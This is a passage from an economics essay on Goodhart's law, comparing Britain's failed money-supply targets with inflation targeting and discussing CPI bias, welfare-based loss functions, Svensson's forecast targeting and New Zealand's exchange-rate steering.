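| Goods improve and new ones appear | Mobile phones, which the index left out until 1998 | 0.60 |

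The largest error, which comes from new products and improvements in quality, is also the hardest to estimate. Video recorders, microwave ovens and personal computers entered the index a decade or more after they reached the market, when their prices had fallen by at least 80%. Statisticians can record the price of a computer, but they have to judge how much better it is than last year's. A critic in The New York Review of Books thought the commission's conclusions rested on "a high degree of conjecture and speculation".

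The American statistics bureau then made seven changes to its methods. Four former members of the commission estimated the remaining overstatement at between 0.73 and 0.9 points, according to *Consumer Price Index* (2000), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Winship's *Introducing the "More Accurate Consumer Price Index"* (2024) reviews the later research and finds that all the main American indexes very probably still overstate inflation. Between 1973 and 2023, the average hourly wage of production and non-supervisory workers rose by 2% when adjusted by the CPI and by 61.5% when adjusted by Winship's corrected index, because a difference of less than one point a year between the indexes compounded.

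New Zealand's officials made their one-point allowance for such errors from the start. *Part IV. New Zealand* quotes two of them calling it a judgment based on the difficulty of adjusting for new goods and better quality, among other problems. In early 1997, Brash told an audience that the country's Government Statistician was strongly convinced that New Zealand's CPI was less biased than the American one (*The new inflation target, and New Zealanders' expectations about inflation and growth*).

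Gibson and Scobie (2010), in *Using Engel curves to estimate CPI bias*, cast doubt on the Statistician's view. Households spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, so if the CPI were accurate, similar households with the same inflation-adjusted income in 1984 and 2001 should have spent the same share on food. If the later household spent a smaller share, it was probably better off than its adjusted income implied, and the CPI had overstated inflation. By this method, the CPI overstated inflation by an average of more than 1% a year, similar to American estimates. Gibson and Scobie conclude that this bias justified New Zealand's original target but not the later increase. The method is indirect, so a change in eating habits can look like an error in the index.

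A steady error does little harm to a target, because the central bank can aim a point higher, but a changing error matters more. If the commissioners were right, the American reforms removed between 0.2 and 0.4 points of overstatement, so a bank that kept aiming at the same CPI figure would have been allowing that much more true inflation. But the United States had no inflation target at the time. The reforms followed a dispute about pensions and other payments linked to the CPI, which the commission expected to add $1 trillion to the national debt over a dozen years. Gibson and Scobie's average covers years before and after New Zealand adopted its target, so it can't show whether the error grew. There is no sign in these studies that targeting made the CPI a worse measure of the cost of living.

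### From the cost of living to price stability

In *Transparency in monetary policy* (2001), Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, defined price stability as an environment in which inflation is so low and stable that it "does not materially enter into the decisions of households and firms". He used this definition to argue against a numerical target, which he thought would give a false impression of precision. A pound of copper is easy to price, but he asked how anyone could compare the price of a cataract operation over ten years in which the procedure had changed radically. He also warned that inflation could destabilise an economy even if a faulty index failed to show it.

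If Greenspan's definition is right, price stability depends on what people think about when they borrow, save and set prices, and the inflation rate is only evidence of that stability. Price stability would then be much like the hidden internal states that Davies says Goodhart's law is about.

Brash applied the definition to New Zealand in his 1997 speech. Inflation had been very low for six years, he said, but households still expected 3.9% over the coming year. At most banks, close to 90% of deposits were due to mature within six months, because savers would not commit their money for longer. Many people were borrowing at 9 to 11% to buy property, which they thought would protect them against inflation.

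Brash explained their caution with a story about his uncle, who sold an orchard in 1971 and put the $30,000 into 18-year government bonds. The money would have bought 11 Toyota Corollas in 1971, but only one when the bonds matured in 1989. He concluded that New Zealand still had "a little way to go" before it met Greenspan's definition.

The inflation rate can therefore be low for years before people stop worrying about inflation. This delay is different from the collapse that Goodhart described. Households had expected 12.5% inflation in late 1987, so their expectations were falling. A credible target should also strengthen the link between low inflation and people's lack of worry about it, because it gives them a reason to leave inflation out of their plans. The evidence from property is less clear, since rapidly rising house prices gave people another reason to borrow.

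The target also differs from price stability because the agreements set a yearly rate of increase, whereas the 1989 Act called for stability in the general *level* of prices. *Part IV. New Zealand* points out that neither the government nor the Bank undertook to reverse earlier price rises. After inflation of 7.3%, a bank that returns to 2% has met its target again, but prices stay permanently higher. Even with inflation at exactly 2%, the money Brash's uncle lent would have lost 30% of its purchasing power in 18 years, compared with the 90% it actually lost.

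### From price stability to welfare

Economists long assumed that society dislikes both inflation and wasted output, as in the loss function used earlier to explain inflation bias. The economist Michael Woodford and others later derived a function of this kind from the welfare of households. Woodford (2010), in *Optimal Monetary Stabilization Policy*, writes the loss in each period as

L = π² + λ(x − x*)²

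- π is inflation, whose best rate in this model is zero.
- x is the *output gap*, the percentage by which output is above or below its natural level, roughly what the economy would produce if all prices could adjust freely.
- x* is the output gap that policymakers would like.
- λ is the weight on output relative to inflation.

The total loss is the sum of the losses in all future periods, with later ones counting for less. Benigno and Woodford (2004), in *Inflation Stabilization and Welfare*, summarise the central result that, under certain conditions, minimising a loss of this form is approximately the same as maximising the welfare of a typical household, and the best output gap is also zero.

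Inflation appears in the formula because firms change their prices at different times. Erceg (2024) illustrates this with bread in *Discussion of "Progress Towards Flexible Inflation Targeting" by Eggertsson and Woodford*. Suppose ten bakers make different loaves at the same cost, and it would be best to bake equal numbers of each. Costs rise with inflation, and five bakers raise their prices this month while the others wait. Customers switch to the cheaper loaves, so five bakers work too much and five too little, even though the loaves' relative costs and customers' tastes have not changed. Falling prices cause the same distortion in reverse. If prices in general are stable, bakers don't need to change theirs and the problem does not arise.

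The output gap appears because people can work too much or too little. In an overheated economy, what people produce in their last hour of work isn't worth the effort to them. In a slump, they would like to work longer and buy more. Both terms are squared because welfare is nearly flat around its best point, so small deviations reduce it very little.

In *Flexible Inflation Targeting as Optimal Stabilization Policy*, Eggertsson and Woodford (2024) assume that stable inflation and stable output matter only where they help people achieve their own aims. The final goal is household welfare, which both inflation and output affect. λ determines how much a central bank neglects by watching only inflation.

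Erceg calculates the weight as

λ = 3 × 16κ / θ

Here θ (theta) measures how readily customers switch between goods when relative prices change, and κ (kappa) measures how strongly inflation responds to pressure in the economy. The 16 converts quarterly inflation to an annual rate, and the 3 reflects how quickly the burden of extra work outgrows its benefit. When customers switch more easily, uneven prices distort production more, so inflation gets more weight and output gets less.

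| Readiness to switch (θ) | Weight on output if κ = 0.01 | Weight on output if κ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

Inflation one percentage point away from its best rate does as much harm as an output gap of nearly 5% if the weight is 0.04, or about 1% if the weight is 0.96. A central bank that used the 0.04 weight would accept a deep recession to prevent a modest rise in inflation.

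The standard model gives output a low weight because it uses one number for how readily people switch between two bakers and between bread and wine. Eggertsson and Woodford use a separate number for each, citing estimates of 10.5 within an industry and 1.24 between industries. They also assume that firms in the same industry change their prices together, so inflation distorts relative prices only between industries. Few people switch to wine when bread becomes more expensive, so inflation distorts production much less, and the weight on output becomes more than eight times as large.

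Their other extensions have smaller effects. In one, industries differ in productivity, and firms change prices only when their productivity has moved far enough. Some unevenness in prices is then desirable. Laséen, Nessén and Söderström describe the consequences for policy as modest in *The quest for nominal stability*, their summary of the conference where Eggertsson and Woodford presented the paper. In another extension, recessions hit some households' incomes harder than others', and people can't insure against this. The loss function gains a third term, for the gap in spending between the two groups, which strengthens the case for stabilising output. Eggertsson and Woodford say the effect need not be large.

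In other models, the central bank should stabilise something different. When wages as well as prices adjust slowly, the loss includes wage inflation, which the CPI does not measure, according to a result from 2000 by Erceg and two colleagues that Benigno and Woodford describe. In *Optimal monetary policy under menu costs*, Caratelli and Halperin (2025) consider firms that pay a fixed cost whenever they change a price. If productivity changes in one industry, the best policy in the standard model is zero inflation, but in theirs it is to let inflation move in the opposite direction to output. Holding inflation steady would force firms in unaffected industries to change their prices unnecessarily.

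The models also leave out some of the costs of inflation, so these results do not all point towards caring less about it. Erceg mentions distortions in the tax system and the harm to poorer households, whose savings are badly protected against inflation. The loss on the uncle's bonds did not come from bakers changing prices at different times. Stable inflation contributes to welfare in most of these models, but its importance relative to output varies more than twentyfold within Erceg's table alone.

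Governments have also described stable prices as a means to broader goals. In their agreement of December 1996, the minister and the governor of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand sought stable prices so that monetary policy could make its "maximum contribution" to growth, employment and development. The 2007 agreement described price stability as playing an important part in supporting full employment, higher real incomes and a fairer distribution of them (New Zealand Gazette, 2007). By 2018 the stated aim was "wellbeing and living standards" (New Zealand Gazette, 2018). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement on the Conduct of Monetary Policy* (1997) likewise treated a stable currency and full employment as leading to an "ultimate" objective, the prosperity and welfare of the Australian people.

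Inflation can be a final goal for one party and a means for another. The 1989 Act gave the governor price stability as the only objective of monetary policy, so it was his goal, but the government set it as a means to something further. Davies is right about the governor's task, but "not proxies for anything" is too strong as an account of why the government set it.

### Whether the reply is circular

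Since inflation sits in the middle of this chain, a sceptic may suspect that Davies calls it an output only because the target lasted, and that money counts as a proxy only because money-supply targets failed. If people choose the labels this way, no evidence could count against the claim that Goodhart's law affects only proxies.

Davies thinks that when people complain of "teaching to the test" in schools, the real problem is that the exams don't test for the outcomes people want. The danger in this view is that if any exam teachers can exploit counts as the wrong exam, nothing that happens in schools could show that a right one had failed.

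It is mostly unfair to say that inflation was called a goal rather than a proxy only because targeting it worked. New Zealand's officials rejected the monetary base as a target in the 1980s because its link to price stability was unreliable, before anyone knew whether an inflation target would work.

The distinction between a goal and a proxy is still too vague to guide anyone choosing a new target. Parents care whether their children can read, and a reading test measures that fairly directly, but a teacher can still drill pupils in the kinds of question on the test. The fact that people care about something does not show whether a measure of it will stay reliable.

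### A test to apply beforehand

The reader who objected to Davies's smallpox example also suggested a remedy. Where trust is limited, it helps to choose measures that are hard to influence except by the intended route, and the reader noted the obvious problem with letting a central bank compile the inflation statistics. This suggests a test that anyone can apply before setting a target:

1. State the goal separately from the figure.
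2. List the ways in which the figure could improve without the goal improving.
3. Ask which of those the agent, meaning the person or body under pressure to hit the target, controls.

The more of them the agent controls, the more likely the figure is to become unreliable. This prediction can turn out to be wrong, so it avoids the circularity, and it does not depend on whether anybody calls the figure an output or a proxy.

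| Figure and goal | Ways to improve the figure alone | Who controls them |
|---|---|---|
| CPI inflation, for a steady cost of living | Altering the index | The statistics agency |
| | Freezing prices or cutting a sales tax | The government |
| | Pushing up the currency for a while | The central bank, in part |
| Reported smallpox cases, for less smallpox | Searching less, discouraging reports, recording cases as another disease | The vaccination programme, if it also does the counting |
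| School test scores, for educated pupils | Drilling likely questions, neglecting untested subjects, keeping weak pupils away | Mainly the school |

The exceptions in New Zealand's agreements already contained much of the list for inflation. Of the shocks named in the 1996 version, the Bank directly controlled only interest rates. When the CPI still included mortgage interest, a governor could have lowered the figure at once by cutting rates, even though cheaper borrowing would have raised inflation later. Applying the test reveals this flaw, which officials identified in 1990, as well as the Bank's power to calculate underlying inflation itself, which lasted until 1997.

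The currency is harder to deal with. When higher interest rates push it up, the cost of living does fall, but exporters suffer and the relief may be temporary. In the mid-1990s the New Zealand dollar rose sharply while construction costs in Auckland increased by 11.8% in a year. No change to the index would stop a central bank from lowering inflation this way, because it is also one of the normal ways monetary policy works. Otherwise, inflation does well on the test for a central bank that does not compile the statistics, but it would do badly for a government that controls the statistics agency, as Argentina's did.

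The number of smallpox infections is easier to manipulate than Davies's argument suggests. It is as close to the goal as any figure could be, but a vaccination programme that counts its own cases can hide them. Having an independent team count the same cases would largely solve the problem. Davies's distinction between outputs and proxies therefore covers how close a figure is to the goal, but not the separate question of how easily an agent can manipulate it.

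An independent examiner would help less with school tests. Outsiders can set and mark the papers, but the school still decides what to teach and can narrow its lessons to what the exam covers. Another of Davies's readers doubted that anyone can test for what people want education to accomplish, especially across a whole society. If so, schools can't follow the advice to target the thing you care about.

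The test has two weaknesses. The list contains only methods somebody has thought of, so a resourceful agent may find others. The result also depends on the goal. If the goal is welfare and not just a steady cost of living, the central bank has a much more serious way to improve the figure, which is to lower inflation by putting people out of work. With a weight on output of 0.04 this hardly matters, but with a weight near 1 it can do more harm than the inflation it prevents.

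Premise 4 is therefore true for the popular wording, which New Zealand's experience can still refute. For Goodhart's original wording, whether the premise is true depends on which link is meant. The CPI is calculated from the prices people pay, so its connection with the cost of living is much closer than a correlation that happened to hold in the past. Davies is right that Goodhart had something else in mind. The connection between steady inflation and a healthy economy is more like the regularities Goodhart described. One of Davies's readers suspects that this connection is already collapsing under the pressure of the target, and house prices and financial crises are the most likely places to find evidence of that.

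## Why money-supply targets failed where inflation targets lasted

Goodhart stated his law in an article on British monetary policy, and Britain also provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison between the two kinds of target. From 1976 to 1987, the Treasury and the Bank of England tried to reduce inflation with published money-supply targets, which they gave up after years of missing them. In October 1992 they began targeting inflation itself, and Britain still does.

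### What Britain targeted, and why money was expected to predict prices

Britain's main target was *sterling M3*, written £M3. It consisted of the notes and coin held by the public plus the sterling deposits of British residents in British banks. The case for watching it starts from an identity:

growth in money + growth in velocity = inflation + growth in output

*Velocity* is the number of times a year that the average pound is spent on output. The identity is true by definition, but economists can use it to forecast inflation only if velocity is predictable. If velocity is constant and output grows by 2% a year, money growth of 10% means inflation of 8%, and cutting money growth to 4% brings inflation down to 2%.

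Figures from the 1960s suggested that velocity was predictable enough. Fforde, an adviser to the Bank's governor, recalls in *Setting monetary objectives* (1982) that economists found a fairly reliable link between M3, which then included foreign currency deposits, and the country's total money income, and another between M3 and interest rates. The second link, he writes, made it look possible to control money with moderate changes in interest rates. The authorities could then do without their unpopular ceilings on bank lending, and they abolished them in 1971. Banks began to compete for deposits, M3 grew much faster than incomes, and the 1960s equations "proved useless". The regularity broke down soon after officials started to rely on it. Goodhart published his law in 1975, a year before Britain announced its first money target.

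British officials adopted a target for M3 without a working equation for it. In *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, Hotson (2010), drawing on declassified papers and his time as a junior economist at the Bank, quotes the conclusion of a 1977 internal note that there was "no obvious simple, single equation" for M3. Denis Healey, the Labour chancellor, had announced a target of 12% growth in July 1976, largely to calm the financial markets during a run on the pound. He replaced it with a range of 9–13% for £M3 that December, when Britain borrowed from the International Monetary Fund.

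The attraction of £M3 was partly political. Officials could break its growth down as follows:

growth in £M3 = government borrowing − government bonds sold outside the banks + bank lending + net inflows from abroad

A limit on £M3 therefore put pressure on public spending. Hotson calls the system "a conceit intended to shackle the state's spending bureaucracies".

Goodhart, by then the governor's special adviser on monetary policy, was one of the few senior officials who favoured the targets. According to Hotson, he argued that politicians almost always wanted to put off raising interest rates, and that a published target might counteract this. A target could do so even without a close link between money and prices, as long as overshooting it would embarrass a minister who had delayed.

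### How banks and borrowers moved business outside the total

M3 grew by 28% in 1973, and that December the Bank of England introduced a new control on banks, nicknamed the corset. The Bank's 1982 paper *The supplementary special deposits scheme* explains that if a bank's interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate, the bank had to place part of the excess with the Bank of England without interest. The share rose from 5% for a small excess to 50% for a large one. A bank near its limit could lose money by taking more deposits, so it had a reason to arrange the same business in another form.

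Suppose a manufacturer wants to borrow £1 million for three months and an insurance company has £1 million to spare. Normally the insurer deposits the money in a bank, the bank lends it to the manufacturer, and the deposit counts in £M3. Under the corset, the manufacturer can instead issue a bill, a promise to pay in three months. The bank guarantees the bill for a fee and the insurer buys it. The manufacturer still has its loan and the insurer still has a safe short-term asset, but £M3 is £1 million lower. Officials called this the "bill leak".

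Large firms also inflated M3 through "round tripping". Overdraft rates adjusted slowly, so when market rates jumped, firms could borrow on overdraft and deposit the money elsewhere at a higher rate. This added to both loans and deposits, and so to M3, without increasing spending.

In October 1979 the government abolished exchange controls, which let British residents borrow from banks abroad and deposit money with them. This made the corset easy to avoid, and the government removed it in June 1980. Lending and deposits returned to the banks' books, which pushed £M3 up sharply for some months. Nigel Lawson, then a junior Treasury minister, told Parliament that removing the corset had "revealed distortions in the recorded figures" (Hansard (1981)).

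Banks and their customers gamed the money-supply figures because the corset penalised each bank for its own contribution to the total. An inflation target does not penalise a shop for raising its prices, so the shop has no reason to hide them from the statisticians, though it would have one under a price freeze like Muldoon's. The evasion in Britain is therefore evidence against the method of control as well as the choice of measure, and enforcing an inflation target with price controls could lead to similar evasion.

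### How far Britain missed its targets

Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government, elected in May 1979, put £M3 at the centre of a four-year plan called the Medium-Term Financial Strategy. Its chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, announced in March 1980 that money growth would fall to around 6% by 1983–84, half the rate of the past year (Hansard (1980)). The table, based on Hotson's account, compares the ranges in that plan with the targets the government later set.

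| Year | Range planned in March 1980 | Target set at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | 7–11% | 7–11% |
| 1981–82 | 6–10% | 6–10% |
| 1982–83 | 5–9% | 8–12% |
| 1983–84 | 4–8% | 7–11% |

Hotson says £M3 overshot the first of these targets "by a mile". The plan called for higher interest rates in response, but the government cut its main rate from 17% to 16% in July 1980, to 14% in November and to 12% the following March. Industrial production was falling fast, the pound was very strong, and inflation dropped from 22% in May 1980 to 13% in January 1981. The Bank's governor, Gordon Richardson, said that if you can see frost on the ground and your garden thermometer doesn't show it, you assume the thermometer is broken.

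The 1981 target started from the level £M3 had reached that February, so the government never reversed the overshoot. Howe blamed the overshoot on "special factors" but admitted that these might not be the only causes (Hansard). In 1982 the government set a single range for three measures of money. It suspended the £M3 target in October 1985, set a new range of 11–15% in 1986, and missed that too. From 1987 it published no target for £M3.

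Inflation still came down, but only with a deep recession. £M3 failed as a guide because it signalled loose policy when policy was very tight. Fforde thought the missed targets mattered much less than the government's refusal to stimulate the economy as unemployment rose. In his view, the targets had been vital at first because they let the government start a harsh programme without publishing objectives for output and jobs. An inflation target would have given a less confusing signal in late 1980, since inflation was far too high but falling quickly.

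### What else was different by 1992

Britain's chancellor announced an inflation target of 1–4% weeks after speculators forced the pound out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, a system that had held it close to other European currencies. King (2024), governor of the Bank of England from 2003 to 2013, points out in *Inflation Targets* that chancellors kept control of interest rates until 1997. Central bank independence therefore can't explain the target's results in its first four and a half years, which are the fairest comparison with the money targets. The Bank did gain one new power in that period. From February 1993 it published its own *Inflation Report*, which made it harder for a chancellor to quietly ignore its analysis.

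Other differences favoured the inflation target. Inflation was about 13% when Healey announced his first money target, but had averaged 5.5% in the years before October 1992. The money targets coincided with the second oil shock, while the inflation target coincided with a decade of falling inflation across the rich world. Deregulation also distorted the money figures unusually badly in the 1980s. Britain removed exchange controls and the corset and allowed its main banks to move into mortgages, and banks began paying interest on current accounts. A money target introduced in 1992, when most of these changes were over, might have worked better.

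Germany and Switzerland set money targets for many years and had a good record with them. Genberg (2002), in *Inflation Targeting – the Holy Grail of Monetary Policy?*, describes their central banks as perhaps the most consistently anti-inflationary after the early 1970s. He argues that they were really targeting inflation, because they derived their money targets from an inflation goal and switched to other measures of money when the link between money and inflation changed. If so, a central bank can safely use an unreliable proxy as long as it is willing to depart from it. Thatcher's government found this harder because it had staked its reputation on a four-year path for one measure of money.

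Policymakers can hit a money target exactly and still get the wrong inflation rate if velocity changes. The British comparison shows this weakness, which an inflation target avoids, but it can't show that every money target must fail.

### Svensson's better intermediate target

Interest rates take about two years to affect inflation, so a central bank with an inflation target needs something to guide its decisions in the meantime. Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, proposes using the bank's own forecast of inflation two years ahead. If the forecast is above the target, the bank raises interest rates until the forecast falls to the target, and if it is below, the bank cuts them.

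Svensson argues that the central bank's inflation forecast is an ideal intermediate target. A forecast that makes the best use of all available information is, by definition, more closely correlated with future inflation than any other figure the bank has today. It is easier to control than inflation because it leaves out unforeseeable shocks. The bank can also observe it now instead of waiting two years, and can publish it with the reasoning behind it.

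A money target would work as well as an inflation target only if money growth contained all the available information about future inflation. Suppose that velocity is steady, output grows by 2%, and the bank aims for money growth of 4% to get inflation of 2%. Banks then start paying interest on current accounts, people keep more money in them, and velocity falls by 3%. Money growth of 4% now allows total spending to grow by only 1%, so either prices fall or output grows more slowly. To get 2% inflation that year without slowing output, the bank needs money growth of 7%. It can work this out, but only by forecasting inflation first, and then it no longer needs the money target. In Svensson's model, the money growth that delivers the right inflation rate changes every year with inflation, output and the public's demand for money.

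His argument applies to the best possible forecast. Actual forecasts can be biased, as the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's were for years, and a forecast that leaves out something important is no longer the best predictor of the bank's goal.

### A good predictor that stops predicting

Goodhart's law, as he originally worded it, still holds under inflation targeting. A central bank's forecast relies on many statistical regularities, and if the bank uses them well, they disappear from the data.

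Let *x* be an indicator such as factories' order books, measured relative to normal, and suppose that inflation two years later is

π = 2 + 0.5x − 0.5r + e

Here *r* is the interest rate relative to its normal level, and *e* is luck that nobody can predict. At first the bank ignores the indicator and keeps *r* at zero. Later it learns what *x* does and sets *r* equal to *x*, so that its forecast is always 2%.

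| Indicator (x) | Luck (e) | Inflation if the bank ignores x | Inflation if the bank offsets x |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| −2 | +0.5 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| +2 | −0.5 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| +2 | +0.5 | 3.5% | 2.5% |

The indicator's correlation with inflation is 0.89 while the bank ignores it. Once the bank fully offsets the indicator's effect, inflation averages 2% whether orders are high or low, and the correlation is zero. The interest rate is also uncorrelated with inflation, even though it keeps inflation steady. The mechanism is visible only in how the interest rate moves in step with the indicator.

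If the bank offset only half of the effect, the correlation would be 0.71. If it overreacted by half, the correlation would be −0.71, and strong order books would seem to predict *low* inflation. The correlation therefore depends on how the bank responds, and is a poor measure of how strongly orders affect prices.

The same happens in Svensson's full model. Inflation ends up equal to the target plus whatever shocks arrive after the bank has set its interest rate, so nothing known beforehand predicts a miss. Even the forecast doesn't predict one, because it is always 2% if the bank succeeds.

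This collapse differs from that of £M3, which became a worse measure of how much people were borrowing when British lending moved into bills. In the example, order books affect inflation as much as before. An economist who saw only the last column might advise the bank to stop watching order books, and if the bank agreed, the swings in inflation would return along with the correlation.

Economists call this problem "Friedman's thermostat". In a 2003 newspaper article, *The Fed's Thermostat*, Milton Friedman compared America's steadier prices since the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room after a thermostat is installed. The Canadian economist Nick Rowe later drew out the statistical point that the school caretaker's logbook illustrated.

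Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro applied this reasoning to the *Phillips curve*, the tendency for inflation to be higher when unemployment is low. In many countries the link has looked weak or absent since the 1990s. Their paper *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (2019) assumes that the link still exists and works out what the data would look like under good policy. If a surge in spending threatens to raise inflation, the bank restrains spending in advance and no correlation appears. If a jump in costs raises prices, the bank accepts some extra inflation and unemployment, so the two rise together, the opposite of what the Phillips curve predicts. Data that mix the two cases can show a flat line even when the underlying relationship has not weakened.

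McLeay and Tenreyro tested whether monetary policy hides the Phillips curve by comparing American metropolitan areas. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole United States, so it can't cool a boom in a single city. The curve was steeper across metropolitan areas than in national figures. This is good evidence that policy hides part of the relationship, but it doesn't rule out that the relationship has also weakened.

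### The Reinharts' claim that the law caught up with inflation targets

Reinhart and Reinhart (2018) drew a different lesson from the 2010s, when many central banks could not raise inflation to target. In *The Fed should be careful what it wishes for*, they quote Goodhart's original wording and say that central banks had provided "a few more case studies" confirming it. Their main example is the Federal Reserve, which adopted a 2% target at the start of 2012. Inflation on the Fed's preferred index had been below 2% in every quarter but one since then, and its forecasts had repeatedly been too high.

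Carmen and Vincent Reinhart blame the Fed's narrow focus on the domestic economy. American exports and imports together had grown to nearly 30% of national income, more than three times their average in the 40 years before the early 1970s. Many of the country's newer trading partners had large numbers of low-wage workers, whose competition held down costs. Low unemployment at home therefore raised prices less than it used to.

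The Reinharts' account may be a good explanation of why the Fed missed its inflation target, but it is not an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a regularity collapses *because* somebody uses it for control. In their account, world trade weakened the link between unemployment and inflation, and would have done so even without a target. The inflation figure also remained a good measure, since it correctly showed that the Fed was missing its target.

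The misses were also too small to look like a collapse. Howard Davies, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, notes that American inflation averaged 1.75% over the decade to 2020, a quarter of a point below target, and was below target 63% of the time (Davies, 2020). King writes that the pioneers of inflation targeting would have seen such a record "less as a failure and more as nirvana".

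However, the Reinharts' evidence counts against a complacent reading of the thermostat example. A central bank that fully offsets everything it can foresee should overshoot its target about as often as it undershoots. Years of undershooting, with forecasts wrong in the same direction, suggest that the Fed misjudged the economy or lacked room to cut interest rates. The Reinharts also warned, correctly, that central banks preoccupied with low inflation would be badly prepared for high inflation. In August 2020 the Fed changed its framework to deal with undershoots, and by the end of 2021 inflation was well above target.

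### King on the neglect of money

King thinks central banks drew too strong a lesson from the failure of money targets. The link between money and incomes had proved unstable, so economists built models without money or banks. These models determined medium-term inflation by assuming that people expect the official target and that inflation therefore returns to it. King objects that a theory of inflation cannot amount to "inflation will remain low because we say it will". A forecast from such a model ends near 2% whatever the central bank does, so it can't serve as the guide Svensson had in mind.

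During the pandemic, central banks bought large quantities of government bonds. Investors who sold the bonds put the proceeds in their bank accounts, which added to the broad money supply. Similar purchases after 2008 had mostly made up for a contraction in bank lending, but this time they came on top of generous government support, while lockdowns reduced the supply of goods. Broad money grew at an annual rate of more than 26% in the United States in the first half of 2021, and growth peaked at over 15% in Britain and almost 13% in the euro area. King believes that central banks should have seen this growth as a warning of the inflation of 2021–23, but by then most had stopped monitoring the money supply.

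King's argument fits the thermostat example in one respect. He points out that a relationship that changes over time may still be causal, so money's poor record as a predictor did not show that money was irrelevant. The figures may also have become more informative because central banks had stopped targeting them, which removed one motive for banks to move business out of the total. King does not claim this, and a single episode could not establish it.

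The evidence that money growth was the warning central banks missed is mixed. King accepts that energy and food prices caused part of the inflation. He also cites work by Eggertsson and Kohn that found signs of excess demand in the American labour market, where vacancies had reached a record level relative to unemployment by late 2021. A central bank could therefore have seen that demand was too strong without looking at money. And in Britain in 1980, rapid money growth had been a false alarm. King says only that money growth of 15 or 25% should have made central banks ask "what is going on here?", not that they should respond to it automatically.

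## What a focus on inflation left out

King complains that central banks stopped watching a useful warning sign. A wider objection to inflation targets is that central banks meet them in ways that harm things the inflation figure does not measure, such as exporters' incomes, jobs and the safety of the banking system. This can happen even if nobody games the figure.

### An agent with several tasks

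Many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and their workers would respond to a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain this by pointing out that most jobs involve several tasks, some of them hard to measure. A reward for one task makes people work harder at it but draws their attention away from the rest.

Suppose a school caretaker runs the heating and does the repairs. For each task, the first 20 hours a week are worth £30 an hour to the school, and further hours are worth only £10. On a fixed wage, the caretaker works 40 hours and splits them evenly, as the head teacher asked, which is worth £1,200. The head then offers a bonus for warm classrooms. The caretaker now works 45 hours, all of them on the heating, because nobody measures repairs. The first 20 hours are worth £600 and the other 25 are worth £250. The school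 gets more work but £350 less value, and it also pays the bonus.

In this example the thermometer is accurate and the rooms are warm, so the problem is neglect, not gaming. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gamed a state test by giving her pupils the answers to improve her own rating. A teacher who gives up class discussion to drill basic skills is neglecting discussion but not gaming the test, because the pupils do learn those skills.

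One remedy is to weaken the reward for the measured task, and the harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker it should be. Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. An employer can also restrict what the worker does, or put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another. If the school had two part-time caretakers, it could safely pay a bonus to the one who only runs the heating.

A central bank neglects some goals for a different reason. It has plenty of staff, but its one interest rate affects inflation, jobs, the currency and house prices at once. Dividing these goals between two officials therefore requires a second tool.

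### Steering by the exchange rate

Higher interest rates can lower inflation within a year by pushing up the currency, but they take about two years to lower it by reducing spending. According to Svensson's *Independent Review of the Operation of Monetary Policy in New Zealand* (2001), the Reserve Bank of New Zealand looked only two to four quarters ahead in the early 1990s and relied mainly on the currency. Little else could bring inflation back into its target range that quickly.

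The cost fell on exporters. Suppose households spend 40% of their budgets on goods whose prices follow world markets and 60% on things that aren't imported, such as building work. If domestic prices in the second group rise by 4% a year, prices in the first must fall by 1% to hold inflation at 2%, or by 3.5% to bring it down to 1%. If world prices are steady and importers pass on only half of any rise in the currency, the currency must rise by 2% in the first case and 7% in the second. An exporter paid in US dollars then loses up to 7% of its income because strong demand for things like building work is raising prices at home.

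The real movements were larger. Haworth and colleagues report that the New Zealand dollar rose by more than 30% against the US dollar between 1993 and 1997, and that farmers complained it was "driving them into the ground". Policy was not the only cause. Svensson notes that Britain and Sweden, which have bigger and more varied economies, had similarly large swings in their inflation-adjusted exchange rates.

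The floor of the range caused trouble as well as the ceiling. In late September 1991 the Bank thought inflation would fall below its interim range for 1992, so it eased sharply. Within three months the 90-day bank bill rate was 8.8%, down from 14.6% in August 1990, and the currency was at a five-year low. By the end of 1993 the rate was under 5%, and a year later it was over 9%. *Part IV. New Zealand* calls this problem "instrument instability" and attributes it to the narrow range and the one-year horizon. In October 1996, with the currency at an eight-year high against the US dollar, the Bank admitted it was accepting "rather more exchange pressure than might be ideal".

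The method also became less effective. McDermott and Williams say that exchange rate changes affected local prices less as the 1990s went on, so the Bank turned to influencing prices through spending, which took longer. Importers tend to absorb a currency movement in their profits if they expect it to reverse. The swings the Bank caused in the exchange rate may therefore have weakened its effect on prices, as Goodhart's original wording predicts. This inference appears in neither account.

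### The Monetary Conditions Index

From June 1997 the Bank steered by a *Monetary Conditions Index*, which combined interest rates and the currency in one number. In simplified form it was

index = i + ½e

Here *i* is the 90-day interest rate in per cent, and *e* is the percentage by which the New Zealand dollar is above a base level against the currencies of the country's trading partners. The Bank announced the level or path it wanted for the index, with a margin of half a point either side, and let financial markets determine the mix of interest rate and exchange rate. A 1% fall in the currency used up the margin. If the currency fell by 4%, the index fell by two points, and interest rates had to rise by two percentage points to restore it.

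Whether they should rise depends on why the currency fell.

| | Investors lose confidence in New Zealand | Customers abroad buy less |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the currency | 4% | 4% |
| Rise in interest rates that restores the index | 2 points | 2 points |
| Effect on demand before rates change | Higher, because exports are now cheaper abroad | Lower, because the cheaper currency only partly makes up for lost sales |
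| Sensible change in interest rates | Up | Down, or none |

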